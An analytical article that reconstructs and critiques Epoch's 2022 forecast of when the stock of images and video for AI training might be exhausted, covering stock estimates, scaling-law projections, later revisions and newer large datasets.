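# When image and video training data might run out: Epoch's 2022 projection

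## What the 2022 paper projected

Developers gather images, mostly from the internet, to train models that recognise, describe or generate pictures. Training on more images has generally produced better models, so the training sets have grown. If they keep growing faster than people upload new pictures, the largest will eventually contain every existing image, and developers will need another way to improve their models.

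In October 2022, six researchers at Epoch, an institute that studies and forecasts trends in AI, projected when training data might run out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text and how many images the internet holds, and when the largest models would need all of it. They projected that this would happen before 2026 for high-quality text and between roughly 2030 and 2060 for images. Epoch has since revised the text forecast, which made headlines, but not the image forecast.

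### The terms

The *data stock* is all the existing data of one kind that could in principle be used for training. For images, that means every image on the internet, whether or not anyone has trained a model on it.

*Dataset size* is the number of different datapoints that a model learns from. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch's figures, gives the example of showing someone photos of birds. If they see 100 different photos, the dataset size is 100, even if they see each photo many times. The unit depends on the field. Image models count pictures, text models usually count tokens, and video models may count clips, so dataset sizes in different units can't be compared directly.

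The *exhaustion year* is the year in which the largest training dataset equals the stock. Go back to the site with a million pictures, and suppose that the largest training set holds 1,000 of them and grows tenfold a year, while hardly anyone uploads anything new. The two are equal after three years. With ten million pictures on the site it would take four years, so a stock ten times as large buys only one more year at that pace. (Nothing disappears in the exhaustion year, by the way. The pictures are still there for anyone to train on. There just aren't any more to add.)

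A *token* is the unit in which a model reads data. In English text, one token is about 0.8 words on average, so a 400-word page is about 500 tokens. Developers also split images into tokens, but the number per image depends heavily on the method. According to Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, the model Chameleon-34B turns one image into 1,024 tokens, while some efficient encoders use 32. The 2022 projection measures vision data in whole images, which avoids this difficulty.

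A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data and its computing power. Epoch took the one that Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out earlier in 2022 for the language model Chinchilla:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the part of the model's error that more training resources can still remove, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the dataset size. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. If b were 0.5, for example, four times as much data would halve the second term and leave the first unchanged. The worry about data comes from the second term, which stops shrinking if D stops growing, however large the model gets.

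Training is *compute-optimal* when the developer splits a fixed amount of computing power between model size and data in the way that gives the best model. Computing power here means the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. For text, Hoffmann and colleagues put the best split at around 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with one billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens. Data and model size then grow in proportion. Epoch AI calculates that 30 times more data goes with 30 times more parameters and needs 900 times more computing power. A forecast of computing power therefore also gives a forecast of dataset size, because a hundredfold rise in computing power calls for a tenfold rise in data.

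### The six exhaustion years

Villalobos and colleagues estimated six years in which data might run out, one for each of three stocks under two projections of dataset size. The historical projection extends the past growth rate of datasets. The compute projection starts from expected computing power and applies the scaling law. "High-quality" text means the kind developers commonly used for large language models in 2022, such as books, scientific papers and selected web pages, and "low-quality" text means roughly everything on the internet. Each entry below is a median, with the 90% interval in brackets.

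| Data stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4; 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6; 2048.9] |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.5; 2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2; 2025.3] |
| Images | 2046 [2037; 2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032; 2049.8] |

The decimals are fractions of a year, so 2038.8 is the autumn of 2038. The intervals for images are 18 and 26 years wide, so the projections are too imprecise for the decimals to matter.

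Images were projected to run out later than high-quality text, mainly because the largest image dataset was much smaller relative to the available stock. In 2022 it held a few billion images, three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below a stock in the trillions. The largest text dataset was already within one order of magnitude of the stock of high-quality text. Image datasets had also grown more slowly. According to the newsletter article *Will We Have Enough Data?*, which retells the forecast, the largest vision datasets grew by about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year (about 29%) and the largest text datasets by 0.23 (about 70%).

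Images clearly outlast text only in the historical projection, although people often summarise the result as if this were true in general. In the compute projection, images run out slightly earlier than low-quality text, with a median of 2038.8 compared with 2040.5, and the two intervals are nearly the same.

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, the page Epoch published to accompany the paper, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) explain that the historical trend is likely to mislead because an abnormally large increase in computing power over the previous decade had supported it. This suggests that the historical dates are too early. The compute projection is indeed eight years later for low-quality text, but it is seven years earlier for images, because image datasets had grown more slowly than the scaling law would recommend. Whatever its merits for text, then, the argument doesn't explain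 why the compute projection of 2038.8 should be a better guess for images than the historical projection of 2046. Villalobos and colleagues did not choose between them.

The range that most people quote is 2030 to 2060 in the paper's abstract and 2030 to 2070 in its key takeaways. Neither range is in the table. The two image intervals together run from 2032 to 2062.8, which gives 2030 to 2060 when rounded to the nearest decade and 2030 to 2070 when rounded outwards. This probably explains the difference. The range for low-quality text also varies, from 2030 to 2050 on Epoch's page to 2030 to 2040 in the paper's conclusion, where it matches the two medians rather than the intervals. Quoting one projection with its own median and interval is safer than quoting any of these rounded ranges.

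### What the authors claimed for these dates

On Epoch's page, Villalobos and colleagues call their own assumptions "unrealistic". They assumed that current trends in the use and production of data would continue, and that there would be no major innovations in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each datapoint. They had two reasons to think the second assumption would fail. EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from limited data, had recently shown a dramatic gain in data efficiency, though in a different domain. And unlabeled data, which this forecast is about, had never been scarce, so nobody had tried very hard to use less of it.

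Villalobos and colleagues were less confident in their vision models because they had spent less time on them, and thought it best to treat the resulting stocks as "lower bounds rather than accurate estimates". If the true stock of images is larger than estimated, datasets will take longer to reach it, so the projected years for images are more likely to be too early than too late, other things being equal. The 90% intervals don't allow for this, because they reflect only the uncertainty within the model as the researchers built it.

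Running out of data would not necessarily slow AI, and Epoch estimated the chance of a slowdown separately. It gave a probability of about 20% that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. This estimate covers machine learning as a whole, not vision specifically. Since three of the four text medians and one of the two image medians in the table fall before 2040, the low probability suggests that Epoch's staff expected developers to find a way around most of these dates.

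The 20% is the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some Epoch team members. This kind of average gives low answers more weight than an ordinary average does. For two numbers, it is the square root of their product, so answers of 5% and 80% would give 20%, while their ordinary average would be 42.5%. Villalobos and colleagues did not report how many people they polled or how much the answers varied, so the figure is best treated as an informal staff estimate.

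### Three publications with nearly the same name

Anyone who looks up the forecast today is likely to find a later paper that covers only text. The original version, posted to the preprint server arXiv in October 2022, has the subtitle "An analysis of the limits of scaling datasets in Machine Learning". In June 2024 the researchers replaced it with a rewritten paper under the same arXiv number. The main title is still "Will we run out of data?", but the subtitle is now "Limits of LLM scaling based on human-generated data". Epoch's page of 10 November 2022 has the same table as the original version, with "ML data" instead of "data" in the title.

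So a reader who follows an old reference for the claim about images finds a paper that gives no exhaustion year for them. ar5iv, a site that shows arXiv papers as web pages, adds to the confusion because it still has the 2022 title and abstract under the shared arXiv number. Citations for 2038.8 or 2046 should point to the first version or to Epoch's November 2022 page.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expect language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. (That range is an 80% interval, so its width isn't directly comparable with those of the 2022 intervals.) If developers train compute-optimally, the date is about 2028. Many prefer to "overtrain", giving a smaller model more data than is compute-optimal,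 because smaller models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons why the projected date for running out of high-quality text moved from 2024 to 2028. In 2022 they had modelled this text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and papers, totalling about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers later showed that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated text, and because there is far more of it, the estimated stock became five times larger. Others found that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

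This revision is the closest thing to a test of the 2022 method, and the result is mixed. The projection of demand did well. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training sets held around 15 trillion tokens of text and code by 2024, so datasets had passed the old 10-trillion mark about when projected. But the stock turned out not to be a limit, because developers had found more text that was good enough. The new date of 2028 is more than two years past the upper end of either 90% interval from 2022. Part of that gap comes from a change of definition, since the 2024 stock allows for repeated use. Still, if the intervals for text were that much too narrow, the intervals for images, on which less time was spent, deserve no more trust.

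In April 2024, two months before the revision, news coverage of a Stanford study still cited Epoch's projection that the largest models could run out of new text within the year. Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the study's leader did not expect AI companies to feel a real shortage before the end of the decade.

### No newer year for images

Epoch does not appear to have published another estimate of when image data might run out since 2022. Villalobos and colleagues deliberately left images and video out of the 2024 forecast. They argued that text is the main training material for the most advanced models and is more likely to become the bottleneck, because images and video are easier to produce.

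The 2022 paper treated images as the supply for image models. Epoch AI's 2024 scaling report instead treats images and video as an extra supply for general-purpose models that would otherwise run short of text, and estimates how much larger a training run they would allow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, takes the same approach. It argues that data as a whole should last until 2030 on current trends, partly because images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, provided that training on them improves the abilities people care about. Neither report gives a year in which the images themselves run out. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, has no newer forecast for image or video data among its entries from April to November 2026.

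## Estimating how many images and how much video exist

Nobody counts the world's images, so all estimates of the stock rely on a few published statistics, such as YouTube's upload rate, and on assumptions about them. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues made one estimate from the activity of large platforms and another from a market-research forecast. They combined the two into an estimated stock of 4.36 trillion images, growing by about 8% a year. Epoch's researchers later made a new estimate from different inputs and measured it in tokens.

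### The two models of 2022

The platform model begins with YouTube. Villalobos and colleagues counted each second of video as one image, which is reasonable because frames within a second are usually almost identical. They assumed that 10% to 50% of the hours contain usable images rather than, say, a still background, so a ten-minute video contributes 60 to 300 images on average.

Epoch cited an upload rate of 500 hours of video a minute and estimated 120 to 620 billion images for 2022. That rate gives 95 to 473 billion, though the difference is too small to matter here. The published range fits a rate of about 650 hours a minute, halfway between 500 and the 800 that a footnote mentions as a possible newer figure. The researchers probably used both.

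In 2015, users of Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook shared about 3.2 billion pictures a day. Villalobos and colleagues extrapolated this to between 5 and 20 billion a day for 2022. Since people share the same picture more than once, they divided by 5 to 15 shares per image, which left 170 billion to 1 trillion different images a year. They cite no source for the number of shares per image, and the 2015 starting point may be low. *How many pictures?* estimated that people would share at least 2 trillion photos that year, or 5.5 billion a day, when other networks such as WeChat are included.

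To get from one year's images to a stock, the researchers needed the output of every earlier year as well. They used a simple growth model:

images added in a year = world population × share of people online × images per internet user

The platform model uses United Nations population figures and an S-shaped curve, fitted to past data, for the share of people online. It assumes that the number of images added per user each year is constant, so the yearly total is proportional to the number of internet users. The sum of all years to 2022 is about 12.8 times the output of 2022. With roughly 740 billion images added that year, the estimated stock is 9.48 trillion. Another year of output would add 1/12.8 of the stock, which gives a growth rate of about 8%.

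Villalobos and colleagues tested the shape of this curve on monthly Reddit submissions and found that it fitted better than a plain exponential or a plain S-curve. But the test doesn't show that the number of images each person produces stays constant, and it probably doesn't. *How Many Photos Are There?* reports that the number of photos people take grows by 6% to 8% a year. The number of internet users can't grow that fast for long, since it had already passed 6 billion by October 2025, according to Meltwater and We Are Social's *Digital 2026* (2025).

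This flaw is minor. With constant output per user, the stock's growth slows to roughly 4% a year by 2040. If yearly output grew by 7% instead, the stock in 2040 would be about 30% larger, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about its size in 2022.

The external model replaces the platform figures with a single estimate of 50 to 200 billion images in 2022, which the paper attributes to the market-research firm Rise Above Research. Multiplying the geometric mean of that range, 100 billion, by the same 12.8 gives 1.28 trillion. The combined figure of 4.36 trillion lies between the two models' results.

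### A misprint and a missing factor of ten

The paper gives 8.11 trillion as the lower bound of the combined stock, which can't be right because the median is 4.36 trillion. The exponent is most likely a typo, with 8.11 × 10¹² printed instead of 8.11 × 10¹¹, so the real bound would be 811 billion.

The slip affects the claim that the stock was three to four orders of magnitude larger than the largest dataset, which held about 3 billion images in 2022. The median estimate of the stock is 3.2 orders of magnitude larger than that dataset, but the corrected lower bound is only 2.4 orders larger, or about 270 times the dataset.

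The external model's input is a bigger problem. Rise Above Research sells its forecast, but Mylio (2021), a maker of photo-organising software, published a summary. It gives 1.12 trillion photos taken in 2020, a predicted 1.4 trillion for 2021 and over 1.6 trillion for 2023. These figures are all more than ten times the external model's central figure of 100 billion. In 2024, Epoch's own researchers cited the same forecast for one to two trillion photos a year.

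Perhaps Villalobos and colleagues meant to count only the photos that people put online, but the appendix doesn't mention any such adjustment. They may instead have used the wrong number, though this is a guess. They found the forecast through Photutorial, a website that collects photo statistics. PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) cites the same website for 136 billion images indexed on Google Images, which falls inside the range of 50 to 200 billion. If Villalobos and colleagues used that figure, they treated an accumulated total as one year's output.

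With one to two trillion images a year, the external model gives 13 to 26 trillion. If the combined stock were still near the average of the two models, it would be around 11 to 17 trillion, about three times the published figure.

A more direct check is the forecast's number of stored photos, which, according to Mylio, was expected to rise from just under 7 trillion in 2020 to nearly 10 trillion in 2023. That suggests about 9 trillion in 2022, which is seven times the external model's result but less than the corrected 13 to 26 trillion. The corrected figure is higher at least partly because people delete photos and the growth model never removes any.

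Newer counts are similar. The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken* gives over 12 trillion saved photos for 2025, and PetaPixel repeats Photutorial's figure of 14.3 trillion photos in existence. The two aren't independent, because Photutorial builds on Rise Above Research's forecasts. Thom Hogan also pointed out in *The Numbers Don't Add Up* that Photutorial gave 12.4 trillion photos for all of history and about 12 trillion for 2013 to 2023 alone, which leaves almost none for the years before. These figures show that people keep something like ten trillion photos, but they are too imprecise to tell whether the total is 9 trillion or 15 trillion.

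### Converting pictures into tokens

In their June 2024 paper on text, Villalobos and colleagues converted images to text tokens to estimate how much images and video could add to the supply of training data for language models. One earlier study suggested that an image holds at least as much information as about three text tokens, while the encoders that prepare images for a model often use hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues took the geometric mean of these extremes, about 30 tokens per image. A trillion photos a year for ten years would then come to 300 trillion tokens.

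Epoch's estimate for video doesn't follow from its stated inputs. Epoch assumes a trillion seconds of video uploaded to YouTube each year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, which makes 300 trillion tokens. YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic, so Epoch divides by 0.07 to include all other video, which should give about 4,300 trillion. The paper instead gives 100 trillion for YouTube and 1,350 trillion for all video. Those totals are close to what 10 tokens a second would produce, so the calculation probably used 10 instead of 30.

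A lower rate would be defensible because, as Villalobos and colleagues note, most of the useful information in videos may be in the speech, which carries at most four or five tokens a second. But the choice of rate affects how visual data compares with text. They compared the printed totals with about 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web and concluded that visual data would not meaningfully change their forecast. With 4,300 trillion tokens of video, images and video together would hold nine times as many tokens as the text. Adding them would make the total stock ten times larger than the text alone. Language datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that pace the larger stock would last between two and three years longer.

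Two months later, Epoch AI's scaling report used a much better source for the size of YouTube. McGrady and colleagues had estimated from a random sample of videos that the site held about 14 billion, with an average length of 615 seconds, for a total of 8.6 trillion seconds. Ten years at the upload rate of 500 hours a minute would give 9.5 trillion, so two quite different methods agree to within about 10%. The size of YouTube is probably the most reliable input in these estimates.

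The amount of video outside YouTube is much less clear. Epoch AI rounded the total for the whole internet to 10 trillion seconds, reasoning that it is unlikely to be much greater than YouTube's total because YouTube makes up 7% of traffic. In June, the same 7% had been used to multiply YouTube's total by fourteen. Neither use is convincing, because traffic measures how much video people watch rather than how much exists. A two-hour film streamed by a million people produces a lot of traffic but adds only two hours to the stock.

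Epoch AI again used Rise Above Research's forecast of about 10 trillion images. It counted each image and each second of video as 22 text tokens. This rate comes from an efficient encoder that turns a 256 × 256 pixel image into 32 tokens. The encoder picks each token from 2¹¹ possibilities, whereas text tokens typically come from about 2¹⁶. Each image token therefore carries 11/16 as much information as a text token, so 32 of them carry as much as 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

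A combined 20 trillion images and seconds of video, at 22 tokens each, make 440 trillion tokens. Adding these to 500 trillion tokens of text nearly doubles the supply. A doubling would allow training runs about four times larger, since the computing power needed rises with the square of the data. Epoch AI nevertheless describes multimodal data as "plausibly tripling" the supply and allowing training runs ten times larger, but a tripling would need about 50 tokens per image or second of video.

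Epoch AI calls its conversion "an extremely rough guess" and gives a range of 2 to 290 tokens per image or second of video. The table below changes only this rate and keeps Epoch's estimates of 20 trillion images and seconds of video and 500 trillion tokens of text.

| Tokens per image or second | Where the rate comes from | Visual tokens | Text and visual data, compared with text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
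| 2 | Information in a 32 × 32 pixel image beyond its description | 40 trillion | 1.1 times |
| 22 | Efficient encoder, adjusted for its smaller vocabulary | 440 trillion | 1.9 times |
| 255 | What OpenAI charged for an image in GPT-4o in June 2024 | 5,100 trillion | 11 times |
| 1,024 | Chameleon-34B | 20,500 trillion | 42 times |

The same images can therefore be a negligible share of the supply or nearly all of it, depending on how many tokens each image is converted into. More tokens per image doesn't necessarily mean that a model has more to learn, because an inefficient encoder uses more tokens for the same image.

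Epoch AI's range for 2030 is 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens of all kinds, allowing for uncertainty about data quality, repetition and the size of the stock. This would support training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The top of the range is 50 times the bottom for data and about 3,300 times the bottom for computing power. To illustrate the top of the data range, Epoch AI combines 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each, with 2,000 trillion tokens of text. It then doubles the total for growth by 2030, discards 80% as poor quality and assumes the rest is used for training ten times.

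The increase of tenfold or more that Epoch AI suggested in September 2025 relies on existing ways of turning images, video and audio into tokens, and doesn't require finding any new images. With the counts from August 2024, a rate of about 225 tokens per image or second would produce a tenfold increase. That is close to the number of tokens OpenAI charged for an image in GPT-4o. The earlier rate of 22 tokens allowed for encoders becoming more efficient, which alone could explain most of the difference between the two reports.

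None of this moves the dates in the 2022 projection, which counts whole images.

### Whether cameras make the supply unlimited

Cameras could record far more video than the web holds, as Villalobos and colleagues discuss in the June 2024 paper. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded for a year, they would capture 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, which the paper estimates is 1,000 times the stock on the web. The same footage would be 20,000 times the smaller count from August 2024.

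Most of that footage would be nearly useless for training. The 2022 paper keeps only 10% to 50% of the hours on YouTube, even though someone chose to film and upload each video there. A camera that runs all day in a corridor mostly records a scene that barely changes. The footage would also be hard to store. At 0.2 megabytes a second, Epoch AI's rough figure for ordinary video, a year of such recording would fill 40 billion terabytes. That is more than all the data that people and machines create, capture or copy in a year, which was 33 billion terabytes according to a 2018 estimate that Villalobos and colleagues cite.

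Still, the objection has some force. If only one second in a thousand were useful, that would leave 200 trillion seconds, 20 times as much as Epoch AI counted on the whole internet. It would join the data stock only if someone recorded and kept it, but developers who ran short could pay for new footage, which would be easier to produce on that scale than human-written text.

### What developers can get hold of

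The estimates so far count all the images and video that exist, but developers can't train on most of them. By PetaPixel's figures, Google Images includes 136 billion of the 14.3 trillion photos in existence, or less than 1%. Google doesn't index every public picture, so the public share is probably somewhat higher, but most photos are on phones and in private accounts. *How Many Photos Are There?* cites Google as saying that its storage service, Google Photos, holds more than 9 trillion photos and videos. Storing people's pictures does not in itself give a company permission to train on them.

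The 2022 platform model includes a lot of private material. Pictures sent over WhatsApp and Snapchat mostly go to friends, and no outside developer can see them. Shared photos make up around 60% of the images the model adds each year. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues warned that using text from social media and messaging apps could expose personal information, and that the risks might outweigh the benefits. Private photos can reveal at least as much personal information as text.

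Copyright also restricts the public part, though Epoch AI argued in August 2024 that it was unlikely to reduce the volume of training data much. It was still disputed then whether training on published text counts as "fair use", the American rule that permits some copying without permission. But individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work, and large publishers could sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media had done with OpenAI. Epoch AI expected a greater effect on the best sources, such as books and reputable news outlets.

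This argument is weaker for images and video because they are concentrated on a few platforms, each of which can forbid automated collection in its terms of service, block it technically or keep the data for its own models. Text is spread over so many websites that losing access to a few of them barely reduces the supply.

The number of images a developer can use depends most on access to YouTube. Applying the 2022 filter of 10% to 50% to YouTube's 8.6 trillion seconds of video leaves between 0.9 and 4.3 trillion usable images. Adding the 136 billion on Google Images gives a stock of 1 to 4.4 trillion, so the published 4.36 trillion is near the top of what a developer with full access to YouTube might use. Without YouTube, the stock would be 136 billion, which is about 45 times the size of the largest dataset of 2022 but about 1/32 of the published stock. Villalobos and colleagues' advice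 to treat their vision stocks as lower bounds therefore holds for the images that exist, but not for those a developer can use. Because Google owns YouTube, the usable stock also differs between developers.

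## Projecting dataset growth and finding the exhaustion year

The exhaustion year depends on how fast training datasets grow and how many images exist. Villalobos and colleagues made two growth projections, both simple enough to rebuild by hand. Rebuilding the compute projection gives a date within a year of the published one, but rebuilding the historical projection gives a date decades later than the published 2046.

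### What the past trend measures

The past growth rate comes from a database of more than 200 notable machine learning models, 55 of them vision systems. Their datasets doubled in size every 41.5 months, with an interval from 30.4 to 48.3 months. That is about 22% a year, or 0.09 orders of magnitude, and Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 18% to 31%. (The 29% that some summaries quote is the rate for 1998 to 2016.)

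This rate describes notable vision models in general, not the ones with the largest datasets. About a third of the notable models from 1998 to 2016 used either MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) or ImageNet (about a million photographs). Researchers often reuse standard datasets so that their results are comparable, so the trend partly reflects this habit rather than how many images a model could use.

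From about 2016, a few far larger datasets appeared. The largest was Google's JFT-3B, with 3 billion images. If ImageNet's million images had grown by 22% a year from 2016, the record in 2022 would have been about 3 million, roughly a thousandth of JFT-3B's size. Villalobos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the jump was the start of a faster trend, so they called the historical projection "very uncertain". They started the projection from the new record but kept a growth rate close to the old one.

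### Working out the year by hand

If the dataset and the stock both grow at steady rates, the time until they are equal is:

years = ln(stock / dataset) / (ln(dataset growth factor) − ln(stock growth factor))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth factor is 1.22 for growth of 22% a year. The numerator measures how far behind the dataset is, and the denominator measures how much it catches up each year.

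In 2022 the estimated stock of 4.36 trillion images was about 1,450 times the size of the largest dataset. If the dataset grows by 22% a year and the stock by 8%, the natural logarithm of that ratio starts at 7.28 and falls by 0.199 − 0.077 = 0.122 a year. It reaches zero after 7.28 / 0.122, or about 60 years, so the images would run out around 2082.

A steady 8% growth rate is too fast for the stock of images, because the stock's growth slows in the 2022 model. Growth would be even slower than in the model if people uploaded the same number of images every year as in 2022. Even then, the exhaustion year would be about 2066, which is later than the end of the published 90% interval in 2062.

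Faster dataset growth doesn't bring the exhaustion year forward to the median of 2046 either. If datasets grow by 31% a year, the top of the quoted range, and the stock never grows, the images last until about 2049. Combining 31% with the smallest stock in the published range (811 billion, once the misprint is corrected) and 8% stock growth gives 2051. A median of 2046 means that exhaustion is as likely before that year as after it, but the quoted ranges leave almost no chance of it happening so early. Datasets would have to grow by about 46% a year to exhaust the central estimate of the stock in 2046.

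The headline inputs therefore do not reproduce the published year, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Anyone trying to trace the calculation can check the code that Villalobos and colleagues put on GitHub, in the repository epoch-research/data-stock. Without an explanation, citing 2046 as the result of extending the 22% trend is unjustified.

### Deriving the dataset from computing power

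In the compute projection, datasets grow with the square root of computing power, following Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. Epoch AI had forecast computing power from data on notable models since 1952. Since about 2010, the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every six months. Spending on computers can't outgrow the economy like that for long, so the forecast assumes that after 8 to 18 years, growth will slow towards a doubling about every 20 months.

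The central compute forecast is 10^25.9 FLOP for 2025, 10^28.7 for 2030 and 10^32.4 for 2040. Under the square-root rule, datasets should grow by about 89% a year in the late 2020s and 54% a year in the 2030s. Both rates are far above 22%, so the compute projection reaches the stock of images sooner.

Reproducing the crossing date also requires a starting amount of computing power. Epoch AI lists 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM, a Google language model from April 2022 whose training run was the largest of its time. If 3 billion images was the right number for that much computing power, the rule gives 13 trillion images in 2038 and 20 trillion in 2039. The stock of images grows from 15 trillion to 16 trillion over the same year, so the two cross in 2038, close to the published median of 2038.8.

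The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are less certain. The forecast is for the largest model of any kind, and the largest models have mostly been language models. PaLI, Google's September 2022 model for images and text, used about a fifteenth as much computing power as the language model PaLM. The projection works for images only if developers increase the computing power they use for images as quickly as they increase the computing power for their largest training runs.

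The forecast is also very uncertain. For 2040, it ranges from 10^29.3 to 10^34.7 FLOP, which corresponds to between 800 billion and 430 trillion images.

The rule came from experiments on text. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged that researchers understood scaling laws less well for vision, partly because images vary in resolution and so don't convert into tokens uniformly.

### Images may need a steeper rule

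Newer experiments suggest that the best amount of visual data grows faster than the square root of compute. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues trained models from scratch on text, images and video, and derived separate scaling laws for language and vision.

Tong and colleagues fixed the amount of computation, C, and varied the size of the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for a given C, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. A model that is too small can't make good use of the data, and one that is too large trains on too little of it, so the error is lowest at a size in between. They found this size by fitting a curve to the errors, then repeated the process for several values of C to measure how the best model size and amount of data changed with C.

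In dense models, which use the whole network for every token, the best amount of training data grew as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision, where C is computing power. The language result is close to a square root (C^0.5). At these rates, 100 times as much computing power calls for about 11 times as much text and 18 times as much visual data. Tong and colleagues calculate that the ratio of visual data to text should be 51 times higher for a model with a trillion parameters than for one with a billion.

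They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The exponent rose to 0.59 for language but barely changed for vision, at 0.64.

Using an exponent of 0.63 instead of 0.5 in the compute projection moves the crossing from 2038 to about 2034, and 0.64 moves it a few months earlier. This small change has a large effect because computing power grows nearly 600,000-fold between 2022 and 2034 in the forecast. With that much growth, an exponent of 0.63 requires five to six times as many images as 0.5 does.

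The year 2034 is only an illustration, because the calculation extrapolates from experiments of up to about 10²¹ FLOP to 10³⁰ FLOP. The scaling law could also be revised, as happened with text, where Hoffmann and colleagues' law replaced an earlier one that recommended a different split between model size and data.

Tong and colleagues also counted tokens rather than images. They resized every picture and video frame to 224 × 224 pixels, so in their experiments the number of tokens was proportional to the number of images. If developers use higher resolutions for larger models, each image will supply more tokens, and the number of images needed will grow more slowly. Developers can also train on the same image several times, which adds tokens but doesn't increase the dataset size as Epoch defines it. The vision exponent is based on how well the models learned to generate images, and might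 differ for models that only recognise them.

### The datasets built since 2022

Google already had more than 3 billion images when the forecast came out. A month earlier, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) had described WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images from the public web, in *PaLI*. But they trained PaLI on only the highest-scoring tenth of its image-text pairs, about 1 billion examples, so PaLI didn't break the record.

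In February 2025, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2025) introduced WebLI-100B, a Google DeepMind dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs, and described models trained on all of it. Growth of 22% a year from 3 billion would have produced a dataset of just under 5 billion images by then, about a twentieth of the size, and wouldn't have reached 100 billion until around 2040. The compute projection, which applies the square-root rule to the starting point used above, was also too low but much closer, reaching 100 billion around 2028.

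The comparison is imperfect because WebLI-100B counts pairs, and the number of different images may be somewhat smaller. The original WebLI had 12 billion captions for 10 billion images. Wang and colleagues removed harmful pictures and personal information but didn't filter for quality. They built the dataset as an experiment to find out whether ten times more data would help. It did on some tests but hardly at all on others. The largest datasets reported earlier had levelled off at around 10 billion pairs.

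WebLI-100B also suggests that Google Images probably has more than the 136 billion images that the previous section used as the stock available to a developer without YouTube. Google DeepMind's dataset is already about three quarters of that size, and its round total of 100 billion looks more like a target than the most Google could find, although it may contain most of the available pictures.

Filtering makes video datasets much smaller. NVIDIA (2025) reports in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* that it started with 35 million hours of footage, or 126 billion seconds. At one image per second, the rate the 2022 paper uses, that is slightly more than WebLI-100B. NVIDIA cut the footage into over 6 billion clips and kept about 4% of them. The remaining 200 million clips last 5 to 60 seconds each, so they total 1 to 12 billion seconds. If they are about as long as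 the average clip before filtering, the total is around 4 billion seconds, not far above the image record of 2022.

NVIDIA kept a much smaller share than the 10% to 50% that the 2022 paper allowed for YouTube, partly because it excluded cartoons and video games to get realistic footage of the physical world. Still, the difference shows why a filtered dataset shouldn't be compared with an unfiltered stock. Applying NVIDIA's filter to both the dataset and the stock would shrink them by the same factor and leave the exhaustion year unchanged.

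Other datasets from 2025 and 2026 are smaller. *Summer-22B* (Ryu and Han, 2025) used about 50 million clips of 3 to 30 seconds each, or 150 million to 1.5 billion seconds in total. The model in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) trained on 145 million images and 24 million videos. *Cosmos 3* (2026) lists 24 million samples, some of them text only, for the part of the model that interprets images and video. That count excludes the images and other data used to train Qwen3-VL, the model that the released versions start from. Counting only the new data can therefore make a model's dataset look much smaller than it is.

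Even less is known about how many images the largest general-purpose models were trained on. Epoch AI's list gives one total for each model's training data, such as 4.9 trillion datapoints for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, without a separate figure for images. Some developers may have trained on more images than WebLI-100B contains without publishing the number.

### Restarting from 100 billion images

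The table below repeats the calculation starting from 2025, with a dataset of 100 billion images and a stock of 10 trillion, roughly the number of photos that people keep. The stock grows by 8% a year in every row. The rows based on computing power use Epoch AI's 2022 forecast, and the last row uses the growth rate Epoch AI found for text datasets.

| Growth of the largest dataset | From 3 billion images in 2022 | From 100 billion images in 2025 |
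|---|---|---|
| 22% a year | 2082 | 2063 |
| Square root of computing power | 2038 | 2035 |
| Computing power to the power 0.63 | 2034 | 2032 |
| Doubling every year | 2034 | 2032 |
| 3.7-fold a year, as for text | 2028 | 2029 |

The growth rate of datasets affects the exhaustion year far more than the starting point does, except when growth is slow. It also determines how much uncertainty about the stock affects that year. Three times as many images would last nine years longer if datasets grew by 22% a year, but less than two years longer if they doubled every year.

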